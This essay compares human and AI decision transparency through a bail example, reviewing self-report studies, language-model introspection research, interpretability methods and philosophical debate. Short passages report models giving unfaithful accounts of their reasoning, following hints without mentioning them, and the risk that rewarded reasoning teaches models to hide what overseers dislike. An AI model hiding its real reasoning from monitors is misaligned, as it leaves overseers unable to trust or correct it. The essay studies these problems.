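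The fitted regression weights accounted for only part of the variation in a doctor's decisions, an average of 42 per cent for the cholesterol drug and 64 per cent in a similar task on preventing migraine. When doctors saw 30 of the patients again about ten months later, the correlation between their old and new answers averaged only 0.35 for the cholesterol drug, against 0.71 for migraine. Neither regression weights nor a doctor's own account can describe a policy that the doctor does not follow consistently.

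In one study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 general practitioners chose which facts about each patient to look at before deciding. Their ratings of importance matched the facts they had looked at better than the facts that had affected their decisions. Doctors may know what they pay attention to and mistake it for what affects their decisions. A doctor who checks every patient's weight could sincerely call it important even if it never changed what she prescribed.

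Harries considered the explanation that doctors know their own weights but have trouble putting numbers on them. If so, they might recognise their policies when they saw them. In the same 2000 paper, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies from sets that included those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one regression had produced, and Harries's thesis rejects this explanation.

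*Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* reported better results for general practitioners, who had good insight into their own strategies. The task gave them eight facts, and most used two or three. One in four ignored coronary heart disease, although the guidelines recommended drugs for every patient who had it. A doctor can evidently describe her policy accurately even when the policy is wrong, so an accurate self-report does not show that a decision was justified.

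### English magistrates and bail

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) provides the closest evidence to the bail example. It studied magistrates, the mostly unpaid judges who handle the great majority of English criminal cases. Dhami posted invented cases to courts across England and Wales, and 81 magistrates from 44 courts completed them. The cases varied in nine facts. The law on bail mentions some of these, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's previous convictions, but not others, such as gender, race and what the police had decided. For each defendant, the magistrates chose unconditional release, release with conditions, or custody. At the end, they ranked the nine facts by importance.

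Estimating nine weights by regression would have taken at least 122 cases per person, far more than magistrates would agree to read, so Dhami used 27 cases to fit simpler models. The best model overall, which she called the Matching Heuristic, checks facts in order of importance and predicts a punitive decision (custody or conditions) as soon as one fact points to it. If none of the facts it checks does so, it predicts unconditional release. For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version checked a single fact.

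The magistrates' own rankings were almost unrelated to the models' rankings. The average correlation was 0.09, and only one of the 81 correlations was statistically significant. Of the 61 magistrates whose model used a single fact, 13 ranked that fact first, compared with about seven expected from random ranking. Magistrates tended to rank the legal facts higher than those facts ranked in their models, and to rank facts such as gender and the police decision lower.

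The models are too weak to prove that magistrates confabulate. The Matching Heuristic predicted 74 per cent of the decisions used to build it and 66 per cent of decisions on seven further cases, where a coin toss would get about half right. A weighted sum did almost as well on the first set. For 57 of the magistrates, the model that fitted best on the first set was not the best on the second. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, and different facts may be decisive in each model. A model can also match someone's decisions well without describing her thinking, just as ProPublica's model of COMPAS could track the scores without showing how COMPAS produced them.

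The magistrates may also have known more than they admitted. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of one bench wrote to object that she was "bringing race into it". Dhami distinguishes what magistrates say publicly from what they privately believe, and her ranking task measured only what they say publicly. Either way, if the models are right, a defendant who relied on the stated reasons would have been misled about what mattered.

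*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a model that weighed all the relevant information. The courts were following earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and previous benches, and those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

*Simply criminal* used the same kind of model to predict how burglars judge whether a house is occupied. Most of the burglars correctly named the fact that mattered most in their own model, a vehicle parked outside. Their answers matched the models better when they replied in their own words than when they filled in ratings. Burglars learn quickly whether they were right about a house, whereas English magistrates received no routine feedback on what happened to the people they released. The law also specified which facts should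 count in the magistrates' decisions, while burglars have no official list of reasons. Either difference could explain the contrast between the two groups, but no one has tested them side by side.

### When to believe a self-report

People report their reasons most accurately when they deliberately compare a few facts they can name, know beforehand that they will have to account for the choice, and have no reason to hide the answer. Someone choosing a flat usually meets these conditions. Self-reports are least accurate about influences that seem irrelevant or shameful, or that nobody thinks to ask about, as with the stocking shoppers. The evidence on professionals is mixed, and experience alone does not seem to help, since the match between stated and modelled policies was no better among Dhami's more experienced magistrates.

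A judge deciding bail may be aware of some influences on her decision but not others. She can probably say fairly accurately whether a defendant's missed hearing counted for more than his pending charge, especially if she deliberately compared them. She is much less likely to know whether his untidy hair in the mug shot made him look unreliable to her, even though the study by Ludwig and Mullainathan suggests that grooming may affect detention. Her written reason could accurately report the facts she weighed and still omit the influence that decided the outcome.

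### The judge cannot decide the same case twice

In the bail example, the court can find out whether the missed hearing affected the neural network's decision by deleting it from the file and running the network again. It can run the same test on a language model that has written out its reasons. It cannot do so with the judge, because if she sees the file again the next morning without the missed hearing, she will remember the defendant and her order. She may stick to the order for consistency, or change it because she has guessed the purpose of the test.

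Waiting until the judge has forgotten the case creates another problem, because people often decide differently when nothing relevant has changed. Dhami included seven cases twice, and according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, only the defendant's name differed in the second version. Just 29 of the 81 magistrates made the same decision both times in all seven cases, yet their average confidence in their decisions was 8.3 out of 10. If a judge releases a defendant the second time, the deleted hearing may be the reason, or she may have decided differently anyway. We would need many repetitions to tell, and she can't forget the case before each one.

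Researchers can get around this by studying many cases or many judges. Regression on a few hundred of the judge's decisions would estimate how much weight she usually gives to a missed hearing, if the files record everything she saw. *On getting inside the judge's mind* notes that sceptics could fault such research for often relying on invented cases, and for never establishing how any particular judge thinks when it pools many judges or uses implausible models. Researchers could also give the 23-year-old's file to 200 judges and include the missed hearing for only half of them. If 70 of the 100 judges who saw the missed hearing ordered detention, and only 40 of the other 100 did, the hearing would clearly matter to judges in general, but the defendant would still not know whether it had mattered to his own judge.

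## Can we learn a language model's reasons by asking it or by looking inside?

Suppose the court also tries out a language model, which reads the 23-year-old's file, recommends detention and writes that he is a flight risk. The judge could have given the same reason, but the court can clear the model's memory of the case, so researchers can check its self-reports much more closely than hers. They can also study the model's computation directly.

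### Macbeth chooses a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-reports from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a method close to the one psychologists use on people. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. The character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained both models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights. Common sense was no guide to the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

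The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, without the earlier choices visible, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between these reported weights and the weights behind the trained models' choices.

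| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had never seen the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. For these characters, the models could rely only on their existing assumptions about what such a character would like.

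Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models come close to the figure of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, whereas each model's figure pools 500 weights from 100 characters. People were also reporting their own tastes and could remember the choices they had just made. The models had acquired random tastes in training and could not see their choices, but unlike the people, they had practised on correct answers.

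Random weights also make it possible to score well with little accurate information. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that correctly reported whether each attribute counted for or against an option, but gave every weight the same size, would score about 0.87. If it got the direction right only four times in five, it would score 0.52, roughly what the two models scored before they were trained to report their weights.

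The source of the accuracy is also unclear. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they accept that training on Macbeth's choices may simply have made the models tend to describe his tastes correctly. People's accurate reports may likewise come from knowing their own habits rather than from introspection.

### When the reports are accurate

Later experiments show that a model can learn to decide in a certain way long before it can report how it decides. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the study on Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. Every size of model learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. Partway through training, the choices of the version they studied most closely correlated 0.82 with the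 intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. For reasons nobody has explained, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the opposite of how they chose.

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes, so a report can be accurate without being grounded. To look for grounding, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one character's choices, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They then estimated how much each internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means that the two tasks use the components in the same way, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others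 0.08. Scores varied so much within each group that the method cannot establish that any single model's reports are grounded, so a court with only one model to judge could not rely on it.

Training can tie a model's explanations to its behaviour, at least under some conditions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained models to state whether removing the hint would change their answer. They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before this training. The training then changed that behaviour slightly, so some of the explanations were out of date. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. On a harder task, about when a model refuses a request, the figure was 63 per cent. The explanations matched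 the new behaviour better than the old only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better.

Nisbett and Wilson would ask whether an outsider could have done as well, and critics of research on machine introspection have called for the same control. The original models in the first row of the table are only a partial control because they had common sense but no exposure to the characters' choices. A full control would use a different model that had learned from those choices. Binder and colleagues came close to this in 2024, finding that a model could predict its own answers better than a second model trained on those answers.

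Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can describe its own internal activity better than other models can. They trained several models to state what kind of text sets off a given pattern inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The answers were scored from 0 to 100 against existing descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 and a model of the same size from a different family scored 70, but two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77. The advantage seems to come from being built like the model being described.

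Some results count against relying on what a model says about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 an impossible task, in which a system rejected everything they submitted, and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but did nothing to the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used it, much more than after a neutral tool, and in two of the models the drop persisted even when they were instructed to ignore such language. The models were reporting a state rather than giving reasons for a decision, but a court should still be wary of asking a model how sure it is if the wording of the question can change the answer.

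Even the simple test of deleting the missed hearing from the file requires care. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change the result. If the recommendation changes when the hearing is deleted, the court has to check that any other small edit would not have done the same. It can do this by running the model on many differently worded versions of the file, some with the hearing and some without.

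Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, whether or not it reveals how the model reached its answer. This would help a judge who wants to know what considerations she may have missed, but not a defendant who suspects that his surname affected the model's recommendation.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can help cause the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer does not always depend on it. When Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut such reasoning short or put mistakes into it, the answer often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models followed hints in a prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning.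 Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that developers judge written reasoning by whether the answer is right, and a model can reach the right answer by a route it does not write down.

The court could try Lanham's test. After the model writes that the defendant missed a hearing, a clerk could change the sentence to say that he attended them all, then let the model continue. If the model still recommends detention, the recommendation did not depend on that sentence. But it could still depend on the missed hearing, which remains in the file. The written reasoning may be accurate even if the model doesn't need it, so this test alone cannot show that the reasoning is unfaithful.

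The newest models appear to need their written reasoning less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only the text will therefore miss more of what led to the answer. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks good is a risky remedy because it could teach them to hide whatever the developers dislike. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training models to report accurately on their decisions would improve the written reasoning without that risk.

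### Features, circuits and a sum

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. As a network processes a text, its neurons produce numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person could name, such as Texas. A single neuron can be hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons.

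To separate the features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. A person or another model then examines the texts in which a pattern is strongest and labels the pattern. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the patterns may mean nothing to a person. Wrong labels can also be hard to notice. If a pattern labelled "missed hearing" really responds to the court's standard wording for absences, the label will seem right until the model is given files from a court that uses different wording.

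Features that influence one another on the way to an output form a circuit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku used to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test whether the answer depended on that feature, they replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". No one can run this test on a judge, but if the court's model had a feature for untidy appearance, an engineer could turn it down, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and see whether the recommendation changed.

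In the same research, the model gave a wrong account of how it had done a sum. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the total and, in parallel, worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. It combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method also gives 95, so the answer alone could not have shown that the description was wrong. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain sums from text written by people but developed its own way of doing them in training. Nisbett and Wilson explained the stocking shoppers' answers in much the same way.

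Šekrst and Geld point out that the features in such diagrams belong to a substitute network, which the researchers trained to imitate the original because the substitute's parts are easier to see. Rudin's objection to simple models that stand in for a black box applies here too. It applies only partly to the Texas experiment, because the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" took place in the original model. The diagrams also take a great deal of human work for every prompt, so a court with thousands of defendants a year could not order one for each.

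### Planting a concept

If researchers can put a concept into a model's activations, they can also ask whether the model notices. Jack Lindsey tried this at Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To isolate a concept such as capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a similar text without them. He then added the difference, v, to the model's activations, h, while it answered a question:

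h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The model had read that researchers might plant "thoughts" in it, and the question was whether it detected one and what it was about. In this example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, it and Claude Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, the models in regular use never reported one.

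*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, and not just from a tendency to say a certain word. The successful trials give good evidence for the first three conditions, because the model reported the planted concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. The evidence for the fourth is only indirect. Lindsey also cautions that other details in the model's reports, such as a remark that the thought stands out unnaturally, may be confabulated.

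Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When they planted concepts in the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an intrusion in 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time in any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the planted concepts.

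Planting a concept also made Qwen more likely to answer yes to strange questions. With one of the settings that worked well for detection, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported planted thoughts of its own more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect that something is unusual. They argue that the models then guess what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

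If that is right, a model could correctly report that something odd had influenced it but misidentify what it was. When asked about the 23-year-old, it might name the missed hearing because that is the usual reason for detention. But planting a concept disturbs the network in a way that ordinary files do not, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well a model can report an ordinary influence such as a surname.

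### Turning activations into sentences

A newer method aims to translate activations directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation, h, and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance

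‖h − ĥ‖²

between the original activation and the rebuilt one, ĥ. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so its researchers could not check the descriptions directly and used the rebuilding as the test instead. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld objected in October 2026 that this test rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the part about bad news were replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the rebuilt activation might be just as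 good. Changing the activation and watching what the model does next would show which claim was true, but training never includes that step.

Anthropic's own measurements partly support the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description harmed the rebuilding more than removing a false one, though the results were noisy. All of these claims were about the text the model was reading rather than what the model was doing with it. If the test steadily favoured the truth, the share of invented claims should have fallen during training, but it did not.

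The method has nevertheless produced discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating one such user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In a separate test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse".

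Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means, which is sensible when there is something to check against. Suppose a description of the court's model read "defendant missed a hearing, seems dishonest". A clerk could look up the hearing in the file. But to learn whether the model had treated the man as dishonest, and whether that affected its recommendation, someone would have to find the relevant activation and alter it. Šekrst and Geld are right that the method is weakest on claims about a model's hidden aims, which are the claims people most want it to settle.

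### What has proved difficult

Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that this had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in the systems that monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved, often to find which part of the situation led the model to act as it did. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

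In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. In the image model that shaped those early views, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, at least 99 per cent were. If this holds up, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, researchers could study networks directly, without a substitute that might mislead them. They would still have to find out how millions of understandable neurons combine to produce one recommendation.

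### Complete access

A laboratory that holds a model can copy it, clear its memory and run it on the same file thousands of times. It can read every activation, change a single one, or check versions saved during training to see when a behavior appeared. Researchers studying a judge have her words and past decisions, but even a brain scan would not let them swap Texas for California in her reasoning. How much someone can do with a model depends on their access to it. A court that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually vary the file and read the replies, but it can't read or change the activations.

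The clerk could see every number in her 14,100 multiplications and still not understand the model. To understand a recommendation, people need a description in terms they already use, and they need to test it by changing something and checking whether the model responds as the description predicts. They also have to know what to look for. An engineer who suspects that untidy hair matters can search for a feature that responds to it and turn that feature down, but if nobody thinks of hair, nobody will notice its influence among the billions of numbers.

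Running the model on enough versions of the 23-year-old's file would show whether the missed hearing changed the recommendation, more reliably than anything the model writes about itself. Working out how the missed hearing led to the recommendation is much harder, and researchers can currently do it for only a few prompts at a time.

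## Should models be held to a higher standard of transparency than people?

Lipton observed that people are interpretable only post hoc, through what they say after deciding. Courts accept such accounts from judges, so it seems inconsistent to reject a risk score because nobody can follow how it was calculated. Philosophers disagree about whether it is justified to demand more transparency from models than from people who make the same decisions.

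### The case for equal treatment

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue against holding models to a higher standard of transparency than people. They cite evidence that people often don't know what drove their decisions, then give examples from the courts. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome but has no precedent for it may search old cases until she finds some support. When she sentences someone, she can say which factors counted most, but not how she arrived at their weights. Appeals reveal little of this reasoning. Higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was truthful, because only she saw the witness testify.

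People accept an official's decisions if she gives adequate reasons. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to buy a house will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming one decisive factor and defending it. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions have the same form, even though their content differs and more may depend on them. They call this practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that justifies actions. Since a risk score assists or replaces practical reasoning, they conclude that it should be explained in the same way, and that a longer or more technical account would usually help nobody.

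They also think the double standard does harm. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. People in those fields cannot meet such a standard, and better models could do a lot of good there. Suppose an opaque network would let a court jail fewer people without more defendants missing their hearings. If the court rejects the network for being opaque, judges, whose reasoning is also opaque, will jail more people than the network would have.

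### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances" for explaining and predicting behaviour to say what kind of explanation is enough. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance is based on what the parts of a thing do and how they work together. A child can operate a video recorder from the design stance, knowing what each button is for but nothing about the electronics. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, her friends can understand her without a description of her neurons.

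One can take all three stances towards a bail decision. One could describe the judge's order as the result of chemical signals in her brain, as the work of systems for memory and attention, or as the act of someone who believes the defendant will miss court and wants to prevent it. An engineer could describe the currents in the neural network's chips, describe its layers and weights, or say that it treats a missed hearing as a sign of risk. Courts ask judges only for the intentional explanation, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same kind of explanation of a model's decisions.

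They treat beliefs and desires as useful summaries of complicated processes, and don't claim that a network has a mind. They suggest equivalent summaries for models, such as a list of how much each factor counted or a statement of what would have changed the result. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest policy if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night.

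### Scale, blame and committees

Zerilli and colleagues consider several reasons for demanding more transparency from machines than from people. One is that a single score can govern millions of cases, whereas a judge decides only those before her. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for more transparency whoever is deciding. This seems right, but applied consistently, it would require more transparency from a score used in hundreds of courts than from any one judge who uses it. A shared score also repeats its mistakes. If one judge counts youth too heavily against defendants, a young man in another courtroom may be treated more fairly, but a score with the same flaw gives him the same extra points in every courtroom.

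Another objection is that people, unlike machines, can lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need these penalties only because they can be tempted to behave badly. Their answer was more convincing in 2018 than it is now. A badly chosen reward can teach a language model to write reasoning that merely looks good. The company that sells a score can also be tempted to keep quiet about the score's faults.

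Committees might make human decisions more transparent, because their members have to defend their views to one another. But Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if the request included "because I have to make copies", although this added no information. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a queue is not a public committee, but the experiment suggests that people may accept a reason without considering whether it is any good.

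They concede that a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there is little point in adopting tools that decide no better than people do. They add that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more *transparent* than people, though others have since argued this.

### When an explanation has to reach the design

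*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) starts from the principle, which Zerilli's team also accepts, that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost. Engineers can often explain how an algorithm works much more clearly than neuroscientists can explain how a brain does, so under this principle algorithms should by default meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

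Their main example is the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had an automatic system that adjusted its angle and relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This description is accurate enough, but to prevent another crash, an engineer has to know that the design let a single faulty sensor cause a disaster.

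Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behavior sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, it would be misleading to say they shout because they want to insult people. But doctors can only sometimes give a design explanation, and nobody can redesign a brain at will. People choose how to build an algorithm, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them more responsible for its decisions than for the decisions of other people.

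Zerilli's team could reply that crash investigators and passengers need different things, much as Zhou and Danks distinguish engineers from the people a system affects. The defendant could receive practical reasons while an expert inspects the design. That reply would answer the objection, but Zerilli's team would be conceding that somebody should inspect the design, and no court requires a similar inspection of a judge. The crash is also weaker evidence about neural networks than about software in general. The aircraft's system followed rules engineers wrote, so investigators could find the faulty one. Inspecting a neural network's design may reveal much less.

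Their other argument concerns networks that have no reasons anyone can state. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one of whose decisive features is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. The network may identify dogs very accurately, yet no belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Dennett allowed explanations in terms of belief only where they help to predict behaviour. If they don't, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue, the design is all that is left to explain. They call such a network a "proper black box". A simpler model could put its decisions into words, but nobody could check whether the words matched what the network had computed.

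Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports that Zerilli later proposed a test: explanations of a model should let people predict its outputs much better than chance, and at least as accurately as they can predict human decisions from the decision-makers' reasons. An explanation could pass even if the features behind it had no names. The test sets a low bar if human reasons predict decisions poorly, and Peters knows of no study that has compared the predictive accuracy of model explanations and human reasons. Since 2021, researchers have also learned to name many features inside networks and to test some of them by changing the activations, so whether a network is truly a black box depends partly on the state of research.

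### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that models may be at least as transparent as people, but argues that the same amount of transparency isn't enough for both, because the amount needed depends on what the hidden part might do. Hill describes human opacity as stable and similar from person to person, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems, however, change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

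Hill begins with some writers' fear that an AI could destroy humanity by following its instructions in a strange way, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. A judge's hidden reasoning will not lead her to do that. In Hill's more ordinary example, people are racist in ways that others have learned to expect, whereas a model may find new ways of discriminating and of hiding it. A plausible explanation could help conceal this, so it would not be reassuring that a model's explanations are as good as a person's.

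Hill denies that this is a double standard, because people should also not trust decisions to a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as those of AI. By this reasoning, a simple score that many courts have used for years, and whose record of errors is known, would need less scrutiny than a new language model.

But people may be opaque in less uniform and less familiar ways than Hill assumes. The models that Dhami fitted to English magistrates' decisions differed in which fact they relied on, and nobody seems to have known that grooming was related to bail decisions until Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on mug shots. Transparency may also not be the best protection against strange behaviour. A court might learn more by testing a model on thousands of unusual files than by reading an account of how it works.

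*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives another reason to think that people are easier to understand than models. Outsiders know the habits and norms that shape human decisions, so they can often explain a decision even if the person who made it cannot. A defence lawyer who knows that a court usually follows the prosecution's request can explain many of its bail orders without asking the judge. Nobody has comparable background knowledge of a new model. However, it is hard to tell this knowledge from a mere feeling of familiarity.

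### Why people think they understand a judge

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In three experiments with about 400 participants each, people read about a person or an algorithm judging how likely a prisoner was to reoffend, how well a job candidate did in a video interview, or whether a scan showed osteoarthritis. They then rated how well they understood how the decision was made, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know. The table gives the average ratings.

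| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding right away thought they understood how judges, recruiters and radiologists make decisions much better than how algorithms do. Among people who had first tried to explain the decision process, the difference almost disappeared for judges and shrank for recruiters and radiologists.

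Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether someone will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Participants rated how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm makes this decision, before and after trying to explain it. Among those told it was easy, the ratings fell by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm. Among those told it was hard, they fell by 0.48 for a judge and 0.91 for an algorithm. So participants' confidence in their own judgement affected how well they thought they understood the judge, but made no significant difference for the algorithm.

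In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm. Their ratings for the radiologist later fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for participants who skipped the writing task. The task again made no significant difference for the algorithm. In a further experiment, the illusion of understanding led people to trust human decisions more.

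The participants were lay people who knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, and they rated their own understanding but were not tested on it. A lawyer who has watched a judge for years may know what to expect from her. Ratings of understanding were also still 0.8 points higher for recruiters than for algorithms after participants had tried to explain the decisions, and Bonezzi and colleagues accept that projection is probably only part of the cause. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on the feeling that human decisions are easier to follow. They also help explain why people hold a double standard, although they cannot settle whether people should.

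### Reasons as commitments

Peters objects that the argument for equal treatment addresses only what reasons reveal about the past. When someone gives a reason, she also commits herself to thinking and acting accordingly. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, people will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid such criticism, people make their later behaviour fit the reasons they gave. A reason that was inaccurate when given can therefore become an accurate guide to what the person will do next. Philosophers call this effect "mindshaping".

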